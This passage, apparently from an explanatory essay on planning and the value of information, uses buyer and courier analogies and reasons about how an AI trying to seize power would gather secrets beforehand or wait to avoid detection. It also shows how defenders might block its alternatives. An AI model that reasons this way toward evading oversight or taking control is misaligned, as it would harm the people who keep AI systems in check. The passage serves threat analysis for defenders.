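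Adapting works best when the planner can survive a mistake. A buyer who loses one boat can make a better offer on the next. An AI trying to seize power might not get a second chance if people noticed the first attempt, so it would have more reason to learn the important secrets beforehand, or to wait until it had a plan that did not need them.

People who know they face such a planner can also try to block its alternatives. If guards block the courier's slow road too, knowing which of the other two roads is guarded is worth 50 again. Blocking every alternative may be difficult. If there are ten, each independently blocked with 80% probability, there is an 89% chance that at least one is open. But a planner that can't tell which ones are open, and can try only one, has only a 20% chance of success.
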